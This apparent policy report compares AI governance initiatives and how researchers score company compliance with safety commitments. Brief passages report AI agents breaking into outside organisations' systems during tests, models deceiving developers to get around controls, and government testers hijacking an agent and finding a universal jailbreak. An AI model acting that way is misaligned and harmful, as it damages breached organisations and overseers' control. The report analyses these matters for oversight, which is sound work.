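An analyst can overestimate the scope of a text that names many subjects. The version of the Paris Call on Government.nl lists red-teaming protocols (methods for attacking a model to find its faults), benchmarking tools and stress-test results as things the planned public repository "could encompass", so a repository with none of these would still be consistent with the text. The table marks "yes" only for firm commitments.

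### Coverage

Coverage is the share of frontier developers, or of their activity, that an initiative binds or includes. Calculating it requires a dated list of developers. The research group Epoch AI tracks trends in AI, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* has estimates up to December 2025 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which are all American. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, which had released some of the strongest Chinese models by then, gives a list of nine.

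| Initiative and date of membership | Of the five American developers | Of all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, with later signatories | 5 (100%) | 6 (67%) |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 5 (100%) | 5 (56%) |
| EU code, September 2026 | 4 (80%) | 4 (44%) |
| Frontier Model Forum, mid-2025 | 4 (80%) | 4 (44%) |
| China's 2023 measures | 0 (0%) | 4 (44%) |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 2 (40%) | 2 (22%) |

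The four developers counted as signing the EU code include xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The figure covers the code and not the AI Act, which also binds Meta and any Chinese developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. The percentages also depend on which developers are listed. Adding Mistral, which has already signed the Paris Call, would raise that initiative's share from 22 to 30 per cent.

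Counting firms gives Moonshot AI and OpenAI equal weight. A second measure, the computing power each developer uses, gives more weight to those that can train and run the most AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably used over 1 million. It was unclear how much Google and Meta used, so we can't calculate exact shares for any of these initiatives, but the figures are enough to show a case where the two measures disagree.

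China's measures cover four frontier developers and the Paris Call covers only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, but those two probably use more computing power than the four. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of roughly 11 to 17 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic together used at least 2.7 million, or at least 16 per cent of that total.

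There is no matching estimate for the four Chinese developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of total compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The other 29 per cent includes xAI's data centres, smaller American cloud companies, governments and every company in China. The four Chinese developers would need more than half of this remainder to draw level at 16 per cent of the world total, which seems very unlikely unless they also rent a great deal from the large American companies. The ownership data do not include every chip in the world.

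The seriousness of a developer's absence also depends on the measure used. By number of firms, an initiative without the four Chinese developers can cover at most 56 per cent of the nine, and one without the five American developers at most 44 per cent, so the two absences look almost equally serious. By computing power, the absence of the American developers is much more serious. Computing power is the better guide to where the largest training runs take place, but it underrates developers that achieve a lot with little of it. DeepSeek-V3 is commonly estimated to have taken about a third of the computation at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and anyone could download its weights. Analysts should therefore publish both figures.

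The analyst also has to measure the computing power that developers use rather than own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that chips Google rents to Anthropic do not count towards Google DeepMind's total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so a calculation based on ownership would give their signatures on the Paris Call almost no weight and give most of the credit to Microsoft.

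The length of a membership list is a poor guide to how many frontier developers it covers. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign the EU code. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. The September list dropped eight names, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, and added one. None of them was a frontier developer, so the code still covered four of the nine frontier developers although the list had shrunk by a quarter.

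### Speed

Speed is the number of months from an initiative's first public proposal to the date a participant first has to do something. For a voluntary initiative, that date is the first deadline participants accepted.

| Initiative | Proposal | First duty | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
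| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 |
| Council of Europe convention | 2022 | None by December 2026 | Over 48 |

China's measures show that binding rules can be made quickly. One regulator published the draft, which needed no agreement from a legislature or another country. Al-Maamari links China's speed to its central control, and also to less transparency and less outside oversight. The AI Act took 13 times as long because 27 governments and the European Parliament had a say. The convention gained 13 signatories within about five months of opening, according to Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But signing alone does not start the treaty's main duties, and the required ratifications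 have come much more slowly.

How long each law took depends heavily on the starting date. The Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and the European Parliament added duties for the models behind such products in June 2023. Counted from then, the wait for those duties was 26 months. SB 53 followed an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction would nearly double SB 53's time, to 23 months. It is best to give both dates.

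The Paris Call has no entry in the table because its text sets no deadline for any action, so its time to a first duty is undefined. People often measure the time from a proposal to a signing ceremony instead, which makes pledges look very fast. By that measure, the Paris Call took one meeting. The UN's Global Dialogue has no entry either, because it places no duties on anyone. Even its first session came 22 months after a UN advisory body recommended such a forum in September 2024.

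### Legitimacy

In this comparison, an initiative is legitimate to the extent that the people it affects have a say in it. A rough scale has four steps: no say, a chance to comment, a seat in the discussion, and a vote on the result. Legitimacy also depends on whether people accept the body in charge, which only surveys can measure.

The best-known count of participating countries is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. It covers seven initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the Council of Europe's drafting group, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 G7 ministers' statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none.

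| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |

The count of seven countries in all seven initiatives partly reflects the choice of sample. Those countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, the members of the G7. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 is stronger evidence, because several of the other initiatives were open to countries outside small groups such as the G7. But the advisory body left out UN initiatives such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and it did not count a country as taking part just because the EU or the African Union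 did.

Whether a regional body's signature counts for its member countries can make a large difference. The signatories to the 2025 Paris summit statement include seven African states and the African Union Commission (Canada's Prime Minister's Office, 2025). An analyst could therefore count either seven or all 54 of Africa's countries as represented. Counting only the seven seems to show more accurately which countries had their own say, because the Commission cannot commit each government to a national policy.

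The UN's Global Dialogue has since given all 193 members a seat, so the gap in representation looks much smaller than it did in 2024. But the Dialogue makes no decisions about what developers do. Natorski also notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. A seat is therefore a small step for a country with no experts to send, and comparing initiatives by membership can lead readers to mistake seats for influence.

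Many participants in the drafting of the EU code could comment on it, but 13 experts wrote it, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

Survey evidence on whom the public trusts to govern AI is limited. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of just over half of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and about the same share trusted the EU. The medians were about 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. These results suggest that many people outside the two leading AI powers would not accept rules from either. The questions covered only governments and the EU, so the results do not show whether people prefer states to companies or to the UN. Answers about China or the United States probably also reflect general opinions of those countries.

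### Ten initiatives in one table

The second column gives obligation, precision and delegation, in that order. "Developers covered" refers to the list of nine.

| Initiative | Bindingness | Developers covered | Months to first duty | Who has a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Low, low, low | 4 | No date | Member companies |
| White House Accord | Low, medium, low | 5 | 3 | One government, six companies |
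| SB 53 | High, medium, high | Those above the computing threshold | 12 | California's voters and legislators |
| China's 2023 measures | High, medium, medium | 4 | 4 | The Chinese state |
| OECD reporting framework | Low, medium, low | At least 3 | 16, to the first call for reports | G7 governments, OECD staff, companies |
| Council of Europe convention | Medium, low, low | 0 so far | Over 48 | States that negotiated it |
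| UN Global Dialogue | Low, low, low | 0 | No duty | 193 states |
| Seoul commitments | Low, medium, low | 6 | 9 | Two host governments, 20 companies |
| Paris Call | Low, low, low | 2 | No date | Governments, companies, civil society |
| AI Act and code | High, medium, high | 4 signed the code | 52 | 27 states, an elected parliament |

China's measures get a medium score for delegation because the regulator has wide powers but no independent court limits how it uses them.

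The clearest trade-off is between legal force and membership. The three initiatives with high obligation each come from a single jurisdiction, counting the EU as one, while the initiative in which every country has a seat imposes no duties. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that states and firms often prefer softer arrangements even though hard law has its own advantages. A government that expects to dislike some future decision will join more readily when no third party can force that decision on it.

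However, soft wording does not guarantee signatures. Only two of the nine developers signed the Paris Call, although no text in the table is worded more softly, while six signed the Seoul commitments, which contain a stricter promise. Timing may explain part of this difference. When companies signed in Seoul, each could still define a severe risk for itself. By November 2026, several had already accepted duties under the EU code or the White House Accord and perhaps saw little to gain from signing another text.

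Speed and representation also tend to conflict. The two fastest initiatives had to satisfy very few people, while the AI Act, which took 52 months, needed the agreement of governments and an elected parliament. SB 53 is a partial exception because an elected legislature passed it and its duties began within a year, but that legislature represents only one American state.

A single score would hide these differences. Suppose we gave each initiative 0, 1 or 2 points each for obligation, coverage, speed and representation, with 2 points for coverage if it included five or more developers and 2 for speed if the wait was under six months. The White House Accord would get 0 for obligation because it has no legal force, 2 for coverage, 2 for speed, and 0 for representation because only one government took part. The AI Act with its code would get 2, 1, 0 and 1. Both would total 4, even though only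 the Act carries penalties.

A quick start does not make up for a missing penalty, as adding the points would assume. Even the three parts of bindingness are hard to add together. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that a precise text indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation, because it leaves a third party less to decide. Abbott and colleagues ask readers not to treat their own table of eight combinations as a strict ranking.

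It works better to decide first what an initiative must have, then compare those that qualify. A government that wants an enforceable duty before a model's release can rule out seven of the ten rows, leaving SB 53, China's measures and the AI Act. If the duty must also address loss of control, China's measures drop out too. The government can then compare SB 53 and the AI Act on coverage and speed, though it may find that neither applies to the developer it is most worried about.

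## Checking whether participants keep their commitments

Membership lists don't show whether participants have kept their commitments. Most of the evidence on that comes from researchers who read what AI companies publish, so it covers companies' documents better than their conduct. Public authorities have also begun to demand documents that researchers cannot see.

### From a promise to a score

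Checking a promise starts with splitting it into duties that an outsider could mark as done or not done. Under the White House Accord, for example, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. This requires the company to sign a contract by that date, choose an independent auditor, and have the auditor examine the controls named in the accord. A company could easily meet the deadline with an auditor that isn't independent.

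The analyst then decides what will count as proof, before looking at any company. A dated announcement that names the auditor may be enough to show that the contract exists. Showing that the auditor is independent requires more, such as published terms that prevent the company from cutting the auditor's findings. The analyst also needs a "cannot tell" mark, because sometimes only the company has the evidence.

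As with the control scores, two people score the material separately and record how often they agree. They publish the rubric and the evidence for each score so others can repeat the work. Before publication, each company sees its draft scores and can respond, since it may know of a document the scorers missed. But an assurance without evidence should not change a score, since every company would give one.

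### The White House commitments of 2023

The first big set of promises to go through most of this procedure came from the Biden White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

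1. attack their own models to find flaws and dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and proper uses
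7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI on major problems, such as climate change and cancer

The July version covered only models more powerful than any yet released. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, which was a lower threshold for most of the companies. The White House did not assign anyone to check compliance with either version.

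*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. On average, a company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent.

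The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Rewards for outside reports averaged 34 per cent, one of the lowest scores, and the protection of model weights averaged even less.

The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in its summary and 23 per cent in its results. The difference seems to come entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in one list and full marks in the detailed table. Palantir's overall score also appears as both 37 and 47 per cent. Readers can trace the problem only because the paper includes all of each company's individual scores, which is a good reason to publish them.

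Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, which the paper calls substantial. But two people giving yes-or-no scores will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used earlier for control scores, corrects for this. The researchers disagreed on the other 117 pairs, a rate of 0.244, and with yes-or-no scores the rate expected by chance cannot be much above 0.5. Alpha was therefore at most about 1 − 0.244/0.5 = 0.51, well below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. The final scores should be more reliable, because the team discussed every disagreement. Still, the first round shows that the vague wording left much to the scorer's judgement.

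### The Seoul deadline and the frameworks themselves

The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 Paris summit is much easier to check. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) came out in September 2024, only four companies had one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. They list six that had published none, including all three Chinese signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They do not place IBM or Samsung in either group, so between 60 and 70 per cent of the signatories had published a framework. The count also depends on whether drafts are included, because xAI published a draft in February 2025 and the final version in August.

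The researchers, who worked at the French non-profit SaferAI, then scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8, and the median was 18. The scale is deliberately harsh, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores partly reflect the companies' choices.

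Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6 per cent. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit outside evaluators.

These scores measure how much a company has promised, and that amount can fall over time. In its February draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, while the August version says it "may" do so. One version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and the next version dropped the figure. Both changes make the frameworks harder to break, so a scorer who looked only at compliance could record an improvement.

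Rankings also depend on whether the scorer considers companies' conduct as well as their promises. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21 per cent) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20 per cent). AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers both, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

### Two broader indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM got 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14.

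The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators, added new companies and collected information differently. The new companies don't explain all of it, since Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that sent in reports, which often contained facts the companies had never published. In 2025 they had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. A company can be open without being careful, and many of the indicators have little to do with misuse or loss of control.

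The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more directly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. In the July 2026 edition, they graded nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern safety frameworks. On "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of far more capable systems, no company scored above a D+, and six failed.

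According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66 overall (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). The numbers are a better guide than the letters, because a C+ starts at 2.3 on the American scale that the institute uses and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

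The index includes a survey that can reveal facts missing from companies' websites. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time in the previous edition.

| Study | What the score measures | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept the 2023 promises | 16 companies, 30 indicators | Mean 53% |
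| Stelling and colleagues | How much safety frameworks commit companies to | 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | Median 18% |
| Wan and colleagues | How much companies disclose | 13 companies, 100 indicators | Mean 40 out of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' judgement of safety practices | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Best grade C+ |

Only the score in the first row measures compliance with a promise.

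### Reports to the OECD

Compliance with the OECD's reporting framework is harder to define because reporting is voluntary. Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not, but since they had no obligation to file, an analyst should record them as non-participants rather than violators.

The OECD reviewed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Its review is useful for comparing how the organisations say they handle risk, but it relies on their own answers. To check whether they do what they say, a reviewer could take an answer such as "outside experts test our models" and ask who tested which model and when.

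The expected yearly update is the closest thing the framework has to a deadline. Anyone can check whether participants meet it by comparing the dates of their published reports, although an on-time report may contain nothing new.

### SB 53 in its first year

California's SB 53 sets more deadlines that can be checked. A large developer has to review its framework at least once a year, as well as meet deadlines for reporting incidents and publishing changes, according to the National Law Review.

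Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in December 2025 and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Stelling and colleagues scored the policy because they found it more comprehensive. If a promise appears only in the policy, California may have difficulty punishing a breach. An analyst therefore has to note which document contains each promise.

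The first public accusation of a breach came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. Scorers also have to decide what a commitment requires, but in this case a court might have to do it.

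The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so outsiders cannot take such a case to court. They also cannot check whether a particular developer reported an incident on time, because the state will publish only anonymous totals of the reports it receives, starting in 2027.

California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, but apparently not under SB 53. The subpoena demands information about incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

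On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices.

One possible reason is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition usually requires a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but it may not cover an agent that breaks into a company's servers and injures nobody. The lawsuit therefore shows that California is willing to act against a developer, but not that OpenAI broke SB 53. A court still has to decide whether OpenAI broke any law. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026.

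### The EU's first requests for information

The European Commission's AI Office gained new powers in August 2026 and used them within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

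In one set of requests, the Office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Some of these companies may not have been breaking the law, because providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Office first has to find out when each model went on sale.

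*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the safety requests, though Constantin's own outlet had not verified it. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the Office had found these insufficient. The requests concern tests in which the companies' agents got into outside organisations' systems. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing, because it exempts research. If it does not, the companies could have complied fully with the Act despite the break-ins.

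A request for information is an early step and does not mean that the Office has found a breach, though a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, who may have information that is not public. Neither Mondaq nor Mätzler mentions any fine so far.

### One company, two promises

Meta's record shows how the wording of a commitment affects its score. In 2023 Meta made a vague promise to the White House to "invest" in protecting unreleased model weights. In Seoul it made a more precise promise to publish a framework before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

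| Promise | Test that the scorer applies | Evidence on Meta | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in security, read loosely | Does Meta spend money on security? | Any company of its size does | 1 of 1 |
| Invest in security, read strictly | Does it store weights securely, watch for insider threats and limit staff access? | Wang and colleagues found no public proof of any of these | 0 of 3 |
| Publish a framework by a date | Did one appear before the summit? | Meta published it on 3 February 2025 | 1 of 1 |

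If the two promises count equally, Meta scores 100 per cent on the loose test and 50 per cent on the strict one for the same conduct. Careful scorers could reasonably disagree about whether Meta kept the security promise, but not about the framework.

Precise wording makes the result depend less on the scorer, and it doesn't favour the company. If the White House had instead asked companies to publish, by 31 December 2024, a description of who can access their unreleased weights, the evidence that Wang and colleagues found would have left little room to argue that Meta had complied. Nearly any company could have claimed success if the Seoul text had asked for "a responsible approach to severe risks".

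A precise promise can still be weak. Meta kept its promise in full by publishing a framework, but Stelling and colleagues scored that framework at 21 per cent. The strict security test may be unsuitable for Meta, which at the time gave away the weights of its main models. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for particular kinds of company.

### When silence is a breach

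Wang and colleagues gave a company zero for an indicator if they found no public evidence that the company met it. But only one of the eight White House promises was about publishing information. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would get the same score as one that leaves them unprotected, and it has a fair reason not to disclose this, since the details could help a thief. The low scores for weight security are therefore a minimum, and true compliance may be much higher.

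Six Seoul signatories have broken their promise to publish a framework. Mistral also signed the EU's code, which requires it to send a framework to the AI Office, so it may well have an unpublished one. That would reassure the Office but would not fulfil the Seoul promise.

The opposite mistake is to treat a published policy as proof that a developer follows it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, and a scorer who read only the framework would have given it credit. xAI then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where developers usually report such results.

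### Easy promises and interested scorers

Companies can keep some promises without any effort. Fourteen of the 16 White House signatories got a full score for marking AI-made sound and images, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either. Leaving out the four indicators for this promise lowers the average score of all the companies from 53 to 47 per cent. Every company also got a point for joining a government consortium, whatever it did there. Scorers can reduce the problem by recording duties that don't apply to a company as "not applicable" and by reporting the average with and without the easiest items.

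A scorer can also have a stake in the result. SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework, and SaferAI's researchers then scored it. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. This doesn't prove bias, because people who know what a good framework contains will probably help to write a better one. The researchers disclosed the connection and published their reasons for every score. Even so, it would have been better if somebody else had scored G42.

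Kevin Klyman, who worked on the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had finished the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. The Future of Life Institute's campaigning gives it a reason to want low grades, although its expert panel does the grading.

Companies that assess themselves have the most obvious stake in the result. Meta said it had met its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Anthropic keeps a web page listing what it has done on each of its commitments, which is a helpful guide to the evidence, provided the scorer also checks that evidence.

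### What these data can compare

The studies support comparisons between companies within the same initiative. OpenAI gave more evidence than Apple that it had kept the same White House promises. Amazon published a framework after the Seoul summit, but Inflection AI did not.

The available figures do not show whether companies keep their promises better under state, industry, international or shared control. We cannot fairly compare the 53 per cent for the White House commitments with the 60 to 70 per cent for Seoul, because the first figure covers 30 duties and the second covers one document. No comparable figure exists for SB 53 or the EU's rules. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about their missing summaries, but we cannot turn that into a rate without knowing how many companies had to publish one. There is even less evidence about industry's own arrangements. The Frontier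 Model Forum says that its members share information, but nobody outside it has scored whether they do.

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary initiative, so it tends to attract those that already do most of what it requires. A law also covers companies that would never have volunteered. If 90 per cent of signatories kept a pledge and 70 per cent of companies obeyed a law with the same content, the law might still have brought more careless companies into compliance.

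Counting known breaches would be a worse measure, because an authority that looks for breaches will find more of them. A pledge that nobody checks will have no known breaches, even if every signatory ignores it. The EU's requests for information and California's lawsuit show that officials there are active.

A company's home country is a poor substitute for data on compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Mistral came last of the nine companies, although the EU leads in regulating AI safety. This ranking is weak evidence about the AI Act, because the index grades many practices that the Act does not require and came out in July 2026, a month before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

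None of these studies scores governments, though governments have made promises too. An analyst could apply the same procedure to the whistleblower channels in the Paris Call by asking each signatory when its channel opened and who has access to the messages.

A fairer comparison of kinds of control would follow one duty across several initiatives, judging the same companies by the same rubric. The best candidate is publishing a safety framework, which both the Seoul commitments and SB 53 require. All five leading American developers had published one by the end of 2025. But each company could use largely the same text to satisfy both requirements, so we cannot tell from a framework's existence whether the company wrote it because of the pledge, because of the law, or for its own reasons.

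## Testing whether the type of control changes safety

An initiative makes people safer only if its rules change what developers do and those changes prevent harm. For example, a rule might require that AI agents have no internet connection during tests. It would improve safety if it led an engineer to close a connection that would otherwise have stayed open, and this stopped an agent from reaching a hospital's server.

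Researchers can often check whether conduct changed, because a new setting or policy takes effect on a known date. Checking whether harm fell as a result is much harder. To compare types of control, researchers would have to measure the effect on harm at least twice, for example once for a state-led initiative and once for an industry-led one, and then test whether the two effects differ by more than chance would explain.

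### Why it is hard to link an initiative to fewer harms

There are very few frontier developers. The list used earlier to measure coverage has only nine, so one company's bad year can change the average of a whole group, and a group of four or five is too small to even out differences in size, products and luck.

Selection is another problem, because careful developers tend to join voluntary initiatives first and would probably have had fewer incidents anyway. A company can also join because it is in trouble and wants to deflect criticism, which biases the comparison the other way. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of company joined cannot tell whether a simple comparison overstates or understates the initiative's effect.

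Several initiatives also start at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Between August and December 2026, an American developer could come under the European Commission's new enforcement powers, the White House Accord and the federal demand for incident reports, while California's SB 53 had applied since January. If the developer's incidents fall in 2027, any of these could be the reason, as could steps taken by potential victims. The payments news site PYMNTS reported that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Successful attacks on banks might therefore fall even if AI developers had not become safer.

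Serious harms are also rare, which makes it hard to detect whether an initiative reduces them. Suppose an initiative halves the number of serious incidents, and we compare two equally large groups of developers, one inside it and one outside. We would need about 47 incidents in the outside group and 24 in the inside group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the outside group has two serious incidents a year, that would take more than 23 years. This calculation treats incidents as independent, so the wait would be longer if one software fault tended to cause several of them.

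### An invented example

In an invented example, some developers sign a pledge and others do not. In the year before the pledge, the signers have 20 incidents and the non-signers have 18. In the year after, the signers have 12 and the non-signers have 14.

The signers' incidents fell by 8, but some of that fall might have happened without the pledge. The non-signers' fall of 4 is our estimate of how much. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

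effect = (signers' change) − (non-signers' change) = −8 − (−4) = −4

The pledge therefore removed 4 incidents, assuming that the signers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the non-signers. If the signers had already planned better safeguards and would have reached 12 incidents anyway, the true effect is zero. The estimate also depends on whether "the same trend" means an equal fall in the number of incidents or an equal percentage fall. The non-signers' incidents fell by 22 per cent, and the same percentage fall would have taken the signers to about 15.6, making the effect about 3.6 incidents.

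In practice, nobody sees the true number of incidents. Suppose both groups at first report half of their incidents. The pledge includes a promise to be open, so the signers start to report 90 per cent, while the others stay at 50 per cent.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers' true incidents | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Non-signers' true incidents | 18 | 14 | −4 |
| Signers' reported incidents | 10 | 10.8 | +0.8 |
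| Non-signers' reported incidents | 9 | 7 | −2 |

An analyst who has only the reports calculates 0.8 − (−2) = 2.8 and concludes that the pledge added 2.8 incidents. The pledge looks harmful in these data, even though it made the signers both safer and more open.

If the signers report a share *r* of their 12 incidents, the apparent effect is (12*r* − 10) − (−2), which is zero when *r* is two thirds. At that point, extra openness hides the whole benefit, and above it a real improvement looks like a deterioration. The error can also favour a bad initiative. If the pledge made companies afraid to admit mistakes and the signers' reporting fell to 25 per cent, their reported incidents would fall from 10 to 3, and the analyst would credit the pledge with removing 5 incidents instead of 4.

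The type of control affects how many incidents are reported. A law that penalises failure to report them will probably produce more reports than a pledge that nobody checks. Ranking the two by reported incidents would then make the law look worse, even if it had prevented more incidents.

### What AI developers have changed so far

Government testing provides the clearest evidence that an initiative changed a developer's conduct. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that testers at the American institute, CAISI, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. The testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks an agent, which let them take over its session and impersonate the user in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said that month that the American and British testers had found a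 universal jailbreak, which worked for many kinds of forbidden request, and that the company had restructured part of its safeguards as a result.

In both cases the change came soon after a specific finding and fixed that problem, so it is hard to think of another cause. Someone else might have found the same flaws later, since developers employ their own testers and some pay outsiders who report bugs. But an attacker might have found them too.

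Both institutes worked by agreement with the companies and could not have ordered any repair, so these cases are evidence for the value of the testers' skill, not of the state's power to compel. The accounts also come from the companies, which have little reason to announce a flaw they decided not to fix.

Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published safety frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline they had accepted in Seoul arrived, though xAI's was a draft. No law required a framework then, so the timing is good evidence that a voluntary deadline affected when companies published.

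It is weaker evidence that companies would not have written the frameworks without the pledge. By the end of 2024, the EU AI Act was law, and California's legislature had passed a bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed. A company that expected legislation might have written a framework anyway. The frameworks also scored poorly for content, so the pledge may have led companies to publish documents without much changing how they built models.

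Comparing developers that signed the EU code with those that refused mostly means comparing the signers with Meta. Meta was the only one of the five leading American developers to refuse, and the Chinese non-signers differ from the signers in too many other ways. Meta already had a framework. It is also subject to the AI Act whether or not it signs, so the comparison can show the effect of signing but not of the law.

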